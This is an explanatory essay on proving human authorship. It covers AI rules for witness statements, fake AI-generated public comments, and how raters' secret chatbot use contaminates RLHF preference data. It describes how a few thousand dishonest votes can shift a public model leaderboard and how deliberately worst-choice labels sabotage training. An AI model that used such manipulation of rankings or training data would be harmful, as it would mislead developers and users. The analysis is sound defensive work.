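*Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2025), a Supreme Court of New South Wales practice note in force since 3 February 2025, sets the strictest current rules. It bars anyone from using generative AI to produce the content of an affidavit, witness statement or character reference, or to alter, strengthen, dilute or rephrase a witness's evidence. Each document must disclose that AI was not used in these ways. The rules also apply to people without lawyers.

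The ban exempts tools that only correct spelling or grammar, transcribe speech, translate or help with formatting. It also allows work that is "merely preparatory" to drafting. Mei could dictate her account and have software transcribe and spell-check it, but she could not ask a chatbot to make the transcript more persuasive.

An August 2025 amendment in New South Wales aligned the restriction on affidavits with the one on witness statements, according to the NSW Bar Association's *Amendment to the Uniform Civil Procedure Rules* (2025). The Local Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note* adopted the Supreme Court's rules, and any later changes to them, from 12 January 2026.

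The Federal Court of Australia took a less prescriptive approach in April 2026. Its *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* requires any use of AI to be consistent with the principle that a witness statement reflects the person's own recollection, knowledge or experience. This focuses more on where the evidence came from than on who edited the wording. It helps witnesses who write badly, but leaves more room for argument about when editing has changed the evidence.

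### The proposed declaration in England and Wales

In its interim report, the Civil Justice Council proposed that lawyers declare that AI had not generated or rephrased the content of a trial witness statement. Both main professional bodies agreed. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, thought that tools that suggest text could lead witnesses to conclusions they might not have reached themselves, according to the law firm CMS.

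The final report, published in October, kept the idea but changed the wording. Witnesses of fact would have to declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statements (Legal Futures, *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"*, 2026). The declaration is still a recommendation, and the Council wants the committee that writes the civil procedure rules to draft a practice direction.

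An honest declaration about AI use could still be wrong if only the witness or only the solicitor signs it. Mei's solicitor may not know that she consulted a chatbot before the interview, and Mei may not know that the solicitor put the interview notes through one afterwards.

"Influenced" is also much broader than "generated". Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* describes lawyers' concern that the word could cover even routine preparation and research. Suppose a chatbot arranges Mei's receipts and messages by date, and reading the list reminds her that the kettle had already tripped a fuse. The memory is hers, but AI arguably influenced the statement. In New South Wales, the same list would probably count as permitted preparation. The Council has said that it is concerned about the result of using AI, not the use itself. That aim is sensible, but it is hard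 for a witness to apply when signing a form.

New South Wales and the Civil Justice Council both treat expert witnesses differently from people who saw an event. An expert may have good reason to analyse a large data set with AI, but others need to be able to test the analysis. New South Wales requires experts to get the court's permission before using AI to prepare a report, identify the parts it helped prepare and normally keep a record of the prompts. The Civil Justice Council recommends that experts disclose enough for the other side and the court to scrutinise their evidence.

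### The stalled US proposals

The main US proposal, proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, would apply when a party offers machine output that resembles an expert's opinion but calls no expert to explain it. According to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, the court would have to find that the output met the same reliability requirements as an expert's testimony. Basic scientific instruments would be exempt. The rule would cover, for example, a program's conclusion about what started Mei's fire, but not Mei's own account of it, even if a chatbot had drafted the account.

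Public comment on the proposal ended in February 2026, and critics called the draft too broad, premature or likely to cause expensive side disputes. In May the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided not to send it to the next stage. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. In June the committee's parent body returned the proposal for further study alongside the separate issue of deepfakes, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The advisory committee scheduled a meeting with technical experts and practitioners for 15 October (Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026)).

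Deepfakes raise a question of authenticity under Rule 901, which requires a party who offers a recording to show that it is what the party claims. The National Law Review distinguishes a 2024 proposal to amend that rule from proposed Rule 707. A fabricated video of the fire would be an authenticity problem, while a faulty analysis of a genuine video would be a reliability problem.

| Rule or proposal | Position | What it addresses |
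|---|---|---|
| New South Wales practice note | In force since February 2025 | Authorship of witness evidence |
| Federal Court of Australia practice note | Issued in April 2026 | Whether evidence is the witness's own recollection |
| Civil Justice Council declaration | Recommended in October 2026 | Authorship of the substance |
| US Rule 707 | Returned for study in June 2026 | Reliability of machine output |
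| US work on deepfakes | Under study | Authenticity of recordings and other items |

Some American judges require disclosure of AI use in court filings. One magistrate judge in Pennsylvania requires anyone who uses generative AI in a filing to name the tool, identify the passages written with it and certify that every citation is accurate. Judges issue such orders mainly in response to filings that cite invented cases. The disclosures can show who drafted a passage, but accurate citations do not show that a witness remembers what the statement describes.

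### What happened in decided cases

In *Godwin v Godwin*, a 2026 High Court case in Leeds, two brothers without lawyers disagreed about how to lay their father's body to rest. The defendant and his former wife disclosed in their witness statements that a "digital assistant" (ChatGPT) had given them limited help with grammar, spelling and presentation. Both said they had written a first draft and that ChatGPT had not added, removed or rearranged any words.

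Doughty Street Chambers' *The Dangers of Using AI to Assist with Witness Statements* quotes a judge's reasons for being unsure that two witnesses' statements were in their own words. Neither witness had supplied the first draft, and both were capable people who could have used an ordinary spelling checker. The judge also found "digital assistant" an odd phrase, and thought either that ChatGPT might have written it or that the defendant might have been trying to obscure his use of AI. He therefore treated the witnesses' evidence cautiously but did not exclude it, and he did not find that ChatGPT had written the statements.

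The missing drafts are the strongest of these reasons, since comparing them could have settled the matter quickly. The phrase is weak evidence, because people pick up unusual expressions from advertisements and software menus. These witnesses attracted suspicion by mentioning the tool, and being open also puts people at a disadvantage in surveys that ask about AI use.

Doughty Street Chambers doubts that courts can reliably identify AI use without an admission, a clear record of how the document was made or some obvious sign. Text detectors are unlikely to help, given their trouble with edited writing. Questioning the witness does not always help either. julia507, in *AI in the family courts*, relays a report of a family case, *M v F*, in which the judge was still unclear how AI had helped with a statement after a witness had answered long and detailed questions about it.

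If a declaration were mandatory, a witness who secretly used a chatbot would have to make a separate false statement about it, and the court could act on that statement if the truth came out. The declaration would not make AI use easier to detect.

Invented facts are easier to expose than borrowed wording. In *Kohls v Ellison*, a US case about a Minnesota law on deepfakes, an expert on misinformation used AI while drafting a declaration under penalty of perjury. The declaration cited academic articles that did not exist. The other side looked for the articles, and the judge excluded the declaration in January 2025. The expert had accepted responsibility for every line, which gave the court grounds to act but did not prevent the errors.

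Cross-examination is good evidence of a witness's own knowledge only if the witness answers without help. Lewis Silkin's *Not so smart glasses* (2026) describes a witness in *UAB Business Enterprise v Oneta* who gave evidence in London through an interpreter, often with pauses after the questions. Pauses are normal with an interpreter, but somebody was coaching him through smart glasses connected to his phone. The judge rejected all of his evidence, including his written statement, according to Bristows' *Witness Coaching 2.0* (2026).

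The Court of Appeal was more lenient in *R v FGD*, a 2026 rape case. The complainant had used AI to prepare for cross-examination, which produced 24 likely questions with suggested answers. The trial judge stopped the case. The appeal court agreed that this was coaching, but ordered a new trial date because the jury could still judge the evidence fairly (Simmons & Simmons' *Court warns of witness coaching by AI*).

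Two facts were decisive. Police had recorded the complainant's main account on video long before the AI was involved, so the coaching could have affected only the answers in cross-examination. The AI's questions and answers were also still on the complainant's phone. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026) explains that the jury could therefore see everything the AI had suggested, whereas human coaching usually happens in private. The court still warned that witnesses should not prepare this way, and that in an extreme case a judge might have to exclude their evidence.

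Some courts already accept more help from AI. Garfield AI, a law firm that regulators have authorised to use AI for small claims, won its first trial in May 2026. CMS reports that Garfield's work included preparing the witness statements, though a barrister presented the case. The rules for small claims are looser, and a freelancer with an unpaid bill may not be able to afford a solicitor. Doughty Street Chambers similarly suggests that AI might help people with learning difficulties or little education express their evidence more clearly. The counterargument is that fluent AI-written statements could make honest witnesses who write their own seem less convincing.

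### Fake comments to governments

When a government agency proposes a rule, it often invites anyone affected to comment. Commenters usually don't swear to what they write, and nobody cross-examines them. Many agencies accept whatever name they type.

The largest known abuse came before modern chatbots. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies accounted for about 8.5 million. The campaign hired marketing firms to recruit supporters of repeal, but most of those firms faked people's consent. The investigation did not find that the broadband companies knew this. A 19-year-old student who supported net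 neutrality used software to submit another 7.7 million comments under made-up names.

An agency that receives thousands of identical letters can easily group them, read one and count the rest. If a model varies each letter, as Reputifly's reviews varied, the agency can no longer tell from the text that the letters have a common source.

In June 2025, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, voted 7–5 against rules to phase out gas-powered appliances. Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 messages opposing the rules through CiviClick, a company that advertised an AI-powered platform for political campaigns. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that the public affairs consultant Matt Klink had hired CiviClick. Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include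 the parent company of the region's gas utility.

The number of messages made the agency suspicious. Its cybersecurity team asked a small group of the people named whether they had sent a comment or authorised one, according to Government Technology. At least three replied that they had not written to the agency and knew nothing about the message (CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI* (2026)). The advocates calling for an investigation want prosecutors to find out who paid for the campaign and whether it used people's identities without consent. CiviClick faces similar allegations in North Carolina, where constituents told local officials that they had not sent messages attributed to them.

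CiviClick's chief executive gave a different explanation, saying the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its own database. If so, 20,000 messages would require a response from about one person in 25. That is possible, and three denials are not enough to establish how many of the other messages were false. But they are serious evidence against the campaign's system for obtaining consent, because a sound system should not have produced messages in the names of people who had never heard of them.

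The messages' effect on the vote is less certain. Planning Magazine describes them as swaying the decision, but the gas utility and its allies had also encouraged mayors and other officials to write, testify and pass resolutions against the rules.

### Contacting a sample of commenters

An agency with 20,000 messages can't investigate them all, but it can choose some at random and ask the people named whether they sent them. The choice should be random because staff who pick the most suspicious messages will find a higher share of fakes than there is overall. If several campaigns have written in, the agency should sample each one separately, so that a low share of fakes in one doesn't obscure a high share in another.

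A small sample can show whether there is a problem. If 5% of the names are false and 60 randomly chosen people all reply truthfully, the chance of at least one denial is:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

Estimating the size of the problem is harder, mainly because many people ignore emails from a government agency. The table compares two hypothetical checks on the same campaign. The last row gives the share of false names in the sample if everyone who didn't reply had sent the campaign's message, and if none of them had.

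| | Email only | Email, letters and phone calls |
|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 400 | 100 |
| Replies | 100 | 80 |
| Denials | 30 | 24 |
| Denials as a share of replies | 30% | 30% |
| Possible share of false names in the sample | 7.5% to 82.5% | 24% to 44% |

Both checks suggest that 30% of the names are false, but the first leaves a range of 1,500 to 16,500 false names among the 20,000, even before accounting for sampling error. The second has a larger sampling error, about nine percentage points either way, but is still far more informative. An agency with limited staff should therefore follow up persistently with a few people instead of emailing thousands once.

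When an agency asks people whether they sent the comments filed under their names, it cannot assume that those who don't reply resemble those who do. An invented person with a dead email address never answers, which makes a comment campaign look more honest than it was. Someone whose name was stolen may be angry and especially keen to reply, which makes the campaign look less honest. A genuine supporter may have clicked a button months earlier and forgotten, so the agency should send a copy of the comment with its question.

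As with Sgcarmart's customers, the contact details should come from an independent source. An agency could use the phone book or a voter list, though these would miss some people.

Asking people in the sample "Did you send this or let someone send it for you?" measures participation, while asking "Do you agree with it?" measures support. A person whose name was stolen might still say yes to the second question. Neither question shows who wrote the message, since a supporter who signed a form letter can truthfully answer yes to both.

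### Identity checks and anonymous comments

Checking identity before accepting a comment would prevent many fake comments, but it would also deter some people with useful information. A gas fitter who reports that an employer ignores safety rules, or a tenant who describes a landlord's faulty heater, could face retaliation if their name appeared on a public website. Identity checks would also exclude people without identity documents, even though agency rules apply to them too.

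As a compromise, the agency could verify the person privately and publish the comment without a name. This would hide a tenant's identity from a landlord, but not from the agency or anyone who obtains its records. An anonymous credential could limit each person to one comment without revealing who they are, though a campaign could still persuade or pay people to use their credentials on its behalf.

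An agency could instead accept every comment and verify only those it intends to count. Confirming an email address is a weak check, since one person can have many addresses, but it would alert people whose real addresses a campaign had used. The agency could then report how many supporters had confirmed their messages and still read the arguments of those who had not.

### Arguments and numbers

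Agencies have good reason to judge a comment only by its arguments and ignore who wrote it. US agencies must consider relevant points in comments, but they do not decide rules by counting comments. If a comment identifies an error in the estimated cost of an electric water heater, staff can check the calculation whether it came from an engineer, a lobbyist or a chatbot. If they discarded the comment because it was submitted under a false name, the error would remain in the rule.

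Judging a comment by its content alone works less well when the evidence depends on the person who wrote it. A claim that replacing a heater cost a family $9,000 is useful only if the family exists, and a language model can generate hundreds of such claims about invented families. An agency that gives weight to these accounts needs to see some invoices or speak to some of the people. Staff also have to spend time reading fake arguments, even those they can eventually reject.

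The number of objections can also be a legitimate consideration. An agency may learn from thousands of genuine objections that a rule affects more people than it expected or that many will resist it. Elected officials on a board have reason to care about this, and people should not need a technical argument for their opposition to count. When an agency is counting objections, it matters little whether a model wrote the letters, just as nobody expects the people who sign a petition to have written it. The agency needs to know that each signatory is a distinct person who agreed to sign.

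Even 20,000 genuine messages would not show what the public thinks. About 17 million people live in the South Coast district, and those whom a campaign persuades to write are not typical of the rest. A board that wants to know how many residents support a rule would learn more from a survey of randomly chosen households, if it could be confident that humans had answered it.

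## How model-written answers enter AI training data

AI developers also need to know that humans answered their questions, because they train models on the answers. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) explains that such a model tends to reproduce the patterns in that text, including harmful ones. Developers then use people's judgements to make the model more helpful and safer, most famously through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

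### From a person's judgement to a model's behaviour

RLHF often begins with people writing example answers for the model to imitate. If the question is how to descale a kettle, an annotator writes the reply that a good assistant would give.

The model then produces two answers to the same question, and a rater records which is better. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a question and an answer and returns a score. It learns to give higher scores to the answers raters chose.

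Finally, the main model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody reads most of these answers, so mistakes in the reward model can pass into the main model unnoticed. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train the main model directly on the raters' comparisons, so the raters' choices matter just as much.

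A computer can run a program to see whether it works, but assessing an advertisement or a financial analysis depends more on human judgement. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on workers who train AI, reports that AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write strict criteria for good work. One worker, called Katya in the article, joined a project run by the data supplier Mercor. Several hundred people were writing questions that users might ask, ideal answers, and detailed lists of what made each answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the results. Katya had to agree to monitoring software on her computer.

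### Points where AI can enter

Contamination is undisclosed model-written material in data presented as human. A worker can introduce it at every stage:

| What the worker should supply | What the worker may secretly do | What the model then learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Example questions | Have a chatbot invent them | Questions that real users may never ask |
| Ideal answers | Paste in a chatbot's answers | Another model's style and mistakes |
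| A choice between two answers | Ask a chatbot which is better | Another model's taste |
| Criteria for a good answer | Have a chatbot draft the list | Another model's idea of quality |
| A review of someone else's work | Have a chatbot do the review | AI-made work that a person should have caught |

Contaminated criteria can do more damage than a contaminated answer, because the developer may use one list of criteria to score thousands of answers. A contaminated choice is the hardest to detect, since the rater submits only a click. Even if the developer blocks pasting, a rater can read a chatbot's verdict on a phone and click the option it chose. The developer can look for odd patterns across many clicks. Peer prediction, for example, scores each rater's answers against other people's.

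Ordinary users supply feedback too, for example by giving a chatbot's answer a thumbs up or down. They have less reason than paid workers to hand the job to AI, but nobody has checked who they are or how carefully they read the answer, and an AI agent can operate their accounts.

Users' conversations with chatbots can also become training material. Consumer versions of ChatGPT allow this unless the user opts out, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, September 2026) reported that contractors read real ChatGPT conversations to help improve OpenAI's models. If a user pastes in a message that another chatbot wrote, and a contractor asks a third chatbot to judge the reply, the record appears to contain a human question and a human rating, although chatbots produced both.

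### From one summarising task to a supply industry

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made the first well-known estimate of how many crowd workers use language models to do their tasks. Around 1 June 2023, they paid MTurk workers $1 each to condense medical abstracts into about 100 words. After removing two duplicates, they had 46 summaries by 44 workers. GPTZero detected only six of ten ChatGPT-written test summaries, so the researchers trained their own classifier on this one task.

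The classifier labelled 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as AI-made. With a stricter threshold, it labelled 15 (33%). The often-quoted range of 33% to 46% reflects the choice of threshold. Because there were so few summaries, the 95% confidence intervals were wider than that range, at 31% to 61% for the higher estimate and 20% to 45% for the lower.

Keystroke records gave the result some support. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human at the stricter threshold. Thirteen pasted summaries shared less than a tenth of their text with the abstract, which suggests that the workers had pasted from somewhere else. The classifier labelled ten of these as AI-made.

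This study is now mainly of historical interest. It was done when ChatGPT was six months old, and like the later Prolific experiment by some of the same researchers, it used a task that models do especially well. Neither study shows how often paid raters let a model choose between two answers.

In *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, Landymore relays a report by the business magazine Inc. on Scale AI, a training-data supplier that labelled data for Google. Inc. obtained internal documents about "Bulba Experts", a project between March 2023 and April 2024 that was supposed to employ specialists. According to the documents, contractors submitted spam that included gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes". These thought processes are presumably written explanations of how to reach an answer, and a model trained on them would learn to imitate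 another model's reasoning.

Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers got paid, and that some returned through a VPN after the company caught them. One former manager said nobody checked whether workers had the degrees clients required. Supervisors were advised to screen submissions with ZeroGPT, a tool for detecting AI-written text.

A Scale AI spokesperson said the story contained many inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". The documents are good evidence that contractors submitted AI-written material, since the company's own staff recorded it. They do not show how much of it reached Google or affected a model.

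### The 2026 researcher survey

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. One hundred of them had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, and 44 of those researchers had seen answers that they believed AI had written. The 44% is a share of researchers, not of answers, because a researcher who noticed one suspicious answer counted the same as one who found hundreds.

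Most of the 44 researchers relied on signs that prove little on their own. Twenty-eight mentioned an AI-like writing style, and 28 mentioned unusually fast work. Nineteen noticed answers that were too fluent or generic, and 14 noticed similar answers from different workers. Leftover formatting marks, also reported by 14, are clearer evidence, because few people type them into a survey box. In nine cases, workers volunteered that they had used AI. Only five used a text detector.

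The researchers also disagreed about what to do with the answers. Twenty-five excluded them, 12 kept them with a label, 11 set them aside for separate analysis, and six kept them without special treatment. Seventeen rejected workers' submissions, 17 blocked the workers, and 13 took no action against anyone. Some did more than one of these.

Thirty-eight of the 100 experienced researchers had collected text to train machine learning models, and 58 had used crowd workers to evaluate models' output. Unlabelled AI answers could therefore affect both a model's training and its evaluation. But the survey's respondents were mainly language-technology researchers, and those worried about AI use were probably more likely to reply. Researchers with over five years' experience reported more AI use than those with one or two, which suggests that some less experienced researchers had failed to notice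 it. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to answer the survey itself.

### What OpenAI's contractors described in 2026

The most recent evidence concerns the people who train ChatGPT. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and accounts from three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which can involve more than 10,000 people. Two said employers had fired people for using AI. One said the firings happened "all the time" and that using AI was the surest way to lose the work quickly. Another admitted using AI and showed Cox an apparent termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of the contractor's work.

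Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, said its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects. It said it invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms has violated this rule.

Reviewers who check other contractors' work are told not to rely on text detectors, because the rules consider them unreliable. They look instead for repeated words, heavy use of dashes and very fast work, and are told to judge the overall pattern rather than any single clue. They are not allowed to use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. They are also not allowed to tell contractors why they suspect AI, because that would help cheats hide it. This makes it hard for an honest contractor with an unusual writing style to contest the suspicion.

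These accounts show that the problem affects projects for a leading laboratory, but they do not give the number of dismissals or contaminated labels. To clean the data after dismissing a contractor, the supplier also has to find and discard what that person submitted before anyone noticed.

Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had trained models for several AI companies. This person either chose between answers at random or picked the worst one to sabotage the training. Those choices were made entirely by a human and would pass any test for AI use, but they were useless as preference data.

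### How a minority of labels can reverse a preference

The damage from secret AI labels depends on how a reward model turns choices into scores. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two answers. If they are equal, the formula gives 50%. If A's reward is one point higher, it gives about 73%. Training searches for rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. When many raters have compared the same two answers and a share *p* chose A, the best fit is:

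r_A − r_B = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Suppose A is a long, polished answer and B is short and blunt. People prefer A 45% of the time, so most prefer B. An AI rater prefers A 70% of the time. If 30% of the labels secretly come from AI, the share of recorded choices for A is:

(0.70 × 45%) + (0.30 × 70%) = 31.5% + 21% = 52.5%

The data now show a majority for A, although most people prefer B.

| Share of labels secretly made by AI | Recorded preference for A | Reward for A minus reward for B |
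|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | −0.20 |
| 10% | 47.5% | −0.10 |
| 20% | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 52.5% | +0.10 |
| 50% | 57.5% | +0.30 |

Collecting more labels from the same mixture of raters would not help. It would only make the developer more certain of the wrong answer.

Careless or malicious raters would do less harm in this example. If the 30% had clicked at random, the recorded preference for A would be 46.5%. If they had deliberately chosen the answer they liked less, as the saboteur did, it would be 48%. B's lead would shrink in both cases, but B would still win. The AI labels reverse the result because nearly all of the AI's errors favor A.

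The last stage of training can then magnify a small difference. Developers usually penalise the main model for moving too far from its starting point, and a number called β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model could give only A or B and began by giving each half the time, ideal training would lead it to choose A with probability:

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)/β)

With β at 0.1, a model trained on the clean labels would give the long answer 12% of the time. The contamination, which shifts the labels by 7.5 percentage points, would raise that to 73%.

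Contamination matters less when people clearly agree. If only 20% of people preferred A, the same AI labels would raise the recorded share to 35%, and B would still win comfortably. If the AI chose A as often as people do, its labels would not change the result. The risk is therefore greatest on questions where people are closely divided and models consistently favor the same answer, which probably include many questions of tone, taste and values.

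### Effects on variety, style and evaluation

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much AI suggestions change people's labels. In their experiment, 410 annotators read excerpts from community conversations and chose which themes each one contained. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by a model. The main test used 200 excerpts about Covid-19 and vaccination in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

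The labels chosen by a majority of annotators included 40% of GPT-4's suggestions when annotators couldn't see them, and between 81% and 87% when they could, depending on how the page presented them. Seeing the suggestions did not make annotators faster, although those annotators also had to answer an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful. They reported feeling more confident.

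The picture of the community also changed with GPT-4's suggestions. Working alone, annotators found only four excerpts in which people based vaccine decisions on data. With the suggestions, they found 19, making data one of the most common motives.

The suggestions also made the annotators look more reliable. All five agreed with 8% of GPT-4's labels when working alone and 38% when the page highlighted those labels in advance. A supplier that treats agreement between workers as a sign of quality could therefore mistake copying for careful work.

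Evaluation suffers for a similar reason. GPT-4 had an average F1 score of 0.47 when measured against labels from people working alone, but the same output scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The second score was higher because those people had moved their labels towards the model's.

These annotators labelled themes rather than choosing between answers, and the researchers gave them the suggestions openly. Someone who secretly consults a chatbot to save effort might copy it more often, but the experiment did not test that.

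It did suggest that models judge in similar ways. Llama, a model from another company, scored 0.44 against unaided people's labels and 0.62 against GPT-4's. Contamination from one model could therefore favour other models too. This is only indirect evidence that models prefer answers in their own style, because agreeing about themes is different from preferring how an answer reads.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports results on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model picks the correct answer. On easy items the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and on hard items the wrong answer does. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, one of the best earlier open reward models, was right on 92.1% of easy items but only 54.0% of hard ones. Chatbots often write long, heavily formatted answers, so a reward model that prefers elaborate style would tend to favour writing like theirs, even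 if a person had chosen every answer in its training data.

Training repeatedly on AI-written text can also remove rare material from what a model learns, an effect called model collapse. International Business Times notes that the reports about OpenAI's contractors do not prove this has happened to OpenAI's systems.

### Votes on public leaderboards

Developers also use votes from the public. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. Arena says it uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into rankings. Under its published policy, the site lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes, and typically more (Arena, 2026).

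A high rank on the Arena leaderboard is valuable. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every major laboratory uses the leaderboard and that its paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue. If a developer uses Arena votes to choose which version of a model to release, those votes shape the product just as a paid rater's choices do.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) tested how easily somebody could distort the ranking, using an offline copy of the site. It found that hiding the models' names gave limited protection, because simple features of the text could identify a chosen model with more than 95% accuracy. Somebody who recognised the model could then always vote for it or against it.

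In the simulation, moving a leading model by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 dishonest votes. Raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes. Lower-ranked models have fewer votes, and 381 dishonest ones were enough to raise the lowest-ranked model tested by four places.

Because the site chooses the models at random, the simulated attacker had to go through about 206,000 comparisons to cast those 3,127 votes. That many comparisons give the site a chance to notice the attack. Limits on each account force an attacker to obtain more accounts, and logins and CAPTCHAs make each account or vote more expensive.

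The site can also compare a voter's choices with those of ordinary users. It calculates how likely an honest visitor would be to cast the same sequence of votes, and investigates if the probability is extremely low. An attacker could avoid suspicion by voting in line with the published ranking whenever the model they wanted to promote was absent from the comparison. The researchers found that the site could expose such attackers by publishing slightly altered ratings, but larger alterations also made the ranking less accurate for everyone else.

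As of January 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no real attempts to manipulate it. The site already had bot protection and usage limits, and was adding logins and reCAPTCHA. The researchers accept that no defence would stop a wealthy attacker from hiring many real people to vote. These measures also do little about a visitor who votes only once but asks another chatbot which answer is better.

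### AI feedback that the developer knows about

Many developers deliberately use AI to label data. This is not contamination, because they choose the model, write its instructions and record which labels came from it. In the earlier example, a developer who knew which 30% of the labels were AI-made could exclude them and recover the human preference of 45%. When raters use AI secretly, the developer cannot make that correction.

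Researchers disagree about whether AI help is acceptable in crowd work. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 61 of the 120 people who answered a question about this described situations in which it could be partly acceptable, most often for editing or grammar. Fourteen said it was never acceptable.

The Skywork project is the best test here of the case for mixing human and AI labels. Liu and colleagues assembled 40 million pairs of answers with recorded preferences, mostly from public sources, and used people and AI together to select or correct them. They kept human-verified labels in a "gold" set and AI labels in a "silver" set. They call the human work "human annotation", although annotators could consult search engines and advanced language models. Annotators had to check facts with a search engine, could not rely completely on a model, and remained responsible for the final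 choice.

Researchers compared several ways of preparing a first batch of data. Each started from the same reward model, which averaged 71.0 across a set of benchmarks.

| Method | Change in score |
|---|---|
| AI filters the data alone | +0.1 |
| People filter the data | +2.3 |
| People see only the conversation and two answers | +0.4 |
| People also see AI-written notes on the task and what to look for | +1.1 |
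| People follow the full procedure, with search and AI tools | +3.2 |

The first two rows come from one experiment and the last three from another, so their scores for human work are not directly comparable. In the second experiment, the three batches of data differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone began. The 0.4-point gain from unaided people could therefore be due to chance, but the 3.2-point gain is too large for that.

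This is strong evidence that people can label better with AI than without it. A rater who can run code or check a date is more likely to choose the correct answer than one who has to guess. The results are also evidence against leaving the work to the AI judges of the time, which added almost nothing alone but improved by 0.9 points when the researchers showed them similar examples that people had labelled. More capable models might now need less guidance.

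Human labels also made it possible to use AI on a much larger scale. In a later stage, AI judges and reward models sorted millions of pairs with no further human work, which produced the largest gains. Adding 12 million unsorted pairs did not improve on the starting model.

The benchmarks measure several things, including correct answers, safety and following instructions, so a higher average need not mean that a model better reflects what people like. On the one benchmark that tests real human preferences, the project's standard 8-billion-parameter model scored 77.3, while the best older model in the comparison, GPT-4o, scored 67.7. This result is evidence against the view that AI help always makes labels reflect human preferences less well. However, the score measures the finished system, so it does not show how much the annotators' tools contributed or how often annotators overruled the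 model they consulted.

The results therefore support using AI openly, under rules and with a person making the final decision, but they do not justify ignoring secret use. A rater who pastes a question into a chatbot and copies its choice is doing what the Skywork rules prohibited.

### Whose preferences the labels record

Even if labels secretly produced by AI raised a model's benchmark scores, their origin could still matter, depending on what the labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* separates three roles for annotators, which it calls extension, evidence and authority.

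When annotators extend the developer's own judgement, they apply rules that the developer has already chosen, such as a ban on instructions for making weapons. An AI may apply these rules as accurately as a person. The developer still needs to know that an AI is doing the work, to test it and correct its mistakes.

When annotators provide evidence, the developer wants to learn something it does not know, such as whether people find a reply condescending. A model may predict their reactions well, but checking this requires comparing its predictions with real reactions. If the human sample secretly contains the model's predictions, the check partly compares those predictions with themselves.

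When annotators have authority, their choices count because people should have a say in how a widely used system behaves. That reason doesn't apply to an AI's choices, even if they accurately predict what people would choose. Similarly, a town would not let a polling company fill in missing ballots, even if it could predict nearly all of them.

A serious objection is that human labels may not record real preferences either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot based on how the question is phrased. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority's view of whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

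Raters' working conditions may also distort labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that these conditions could systematically change which answers raters reward, but presents this as a hypothesis to test, not a finding about any particular model. Katya's experience makes the concern plausible. After Mercor cancelled her first project without warning, she accepted another on a Sunday evening and rated conversations between chatbots and users until she had to sleep.

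Proving that answers came from humans is therefore not enough to establish what people want, but other checks can fail without that proof. For example, a developer can look for people without a settled opinion by asking the same question again and seeing whether the answer changes. A chatbot that consistently picks long answers could pass that test more easily than an honest person who is unsure. A developer who removed inconsistent raters before looking for secret AI use might then keep the chatbot's labels and discard the person's, which would make the data more consistent but reduce the share that came from people.

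## Scoring labels when there is no text to inspect

A click on "answer A is better" has no writing style, so a buyer of labels has to look at the pattern of a rater's choices over many items. The buyer can compare this pattern with known answers, those of other raters or a model's choices.

### Known-answer items

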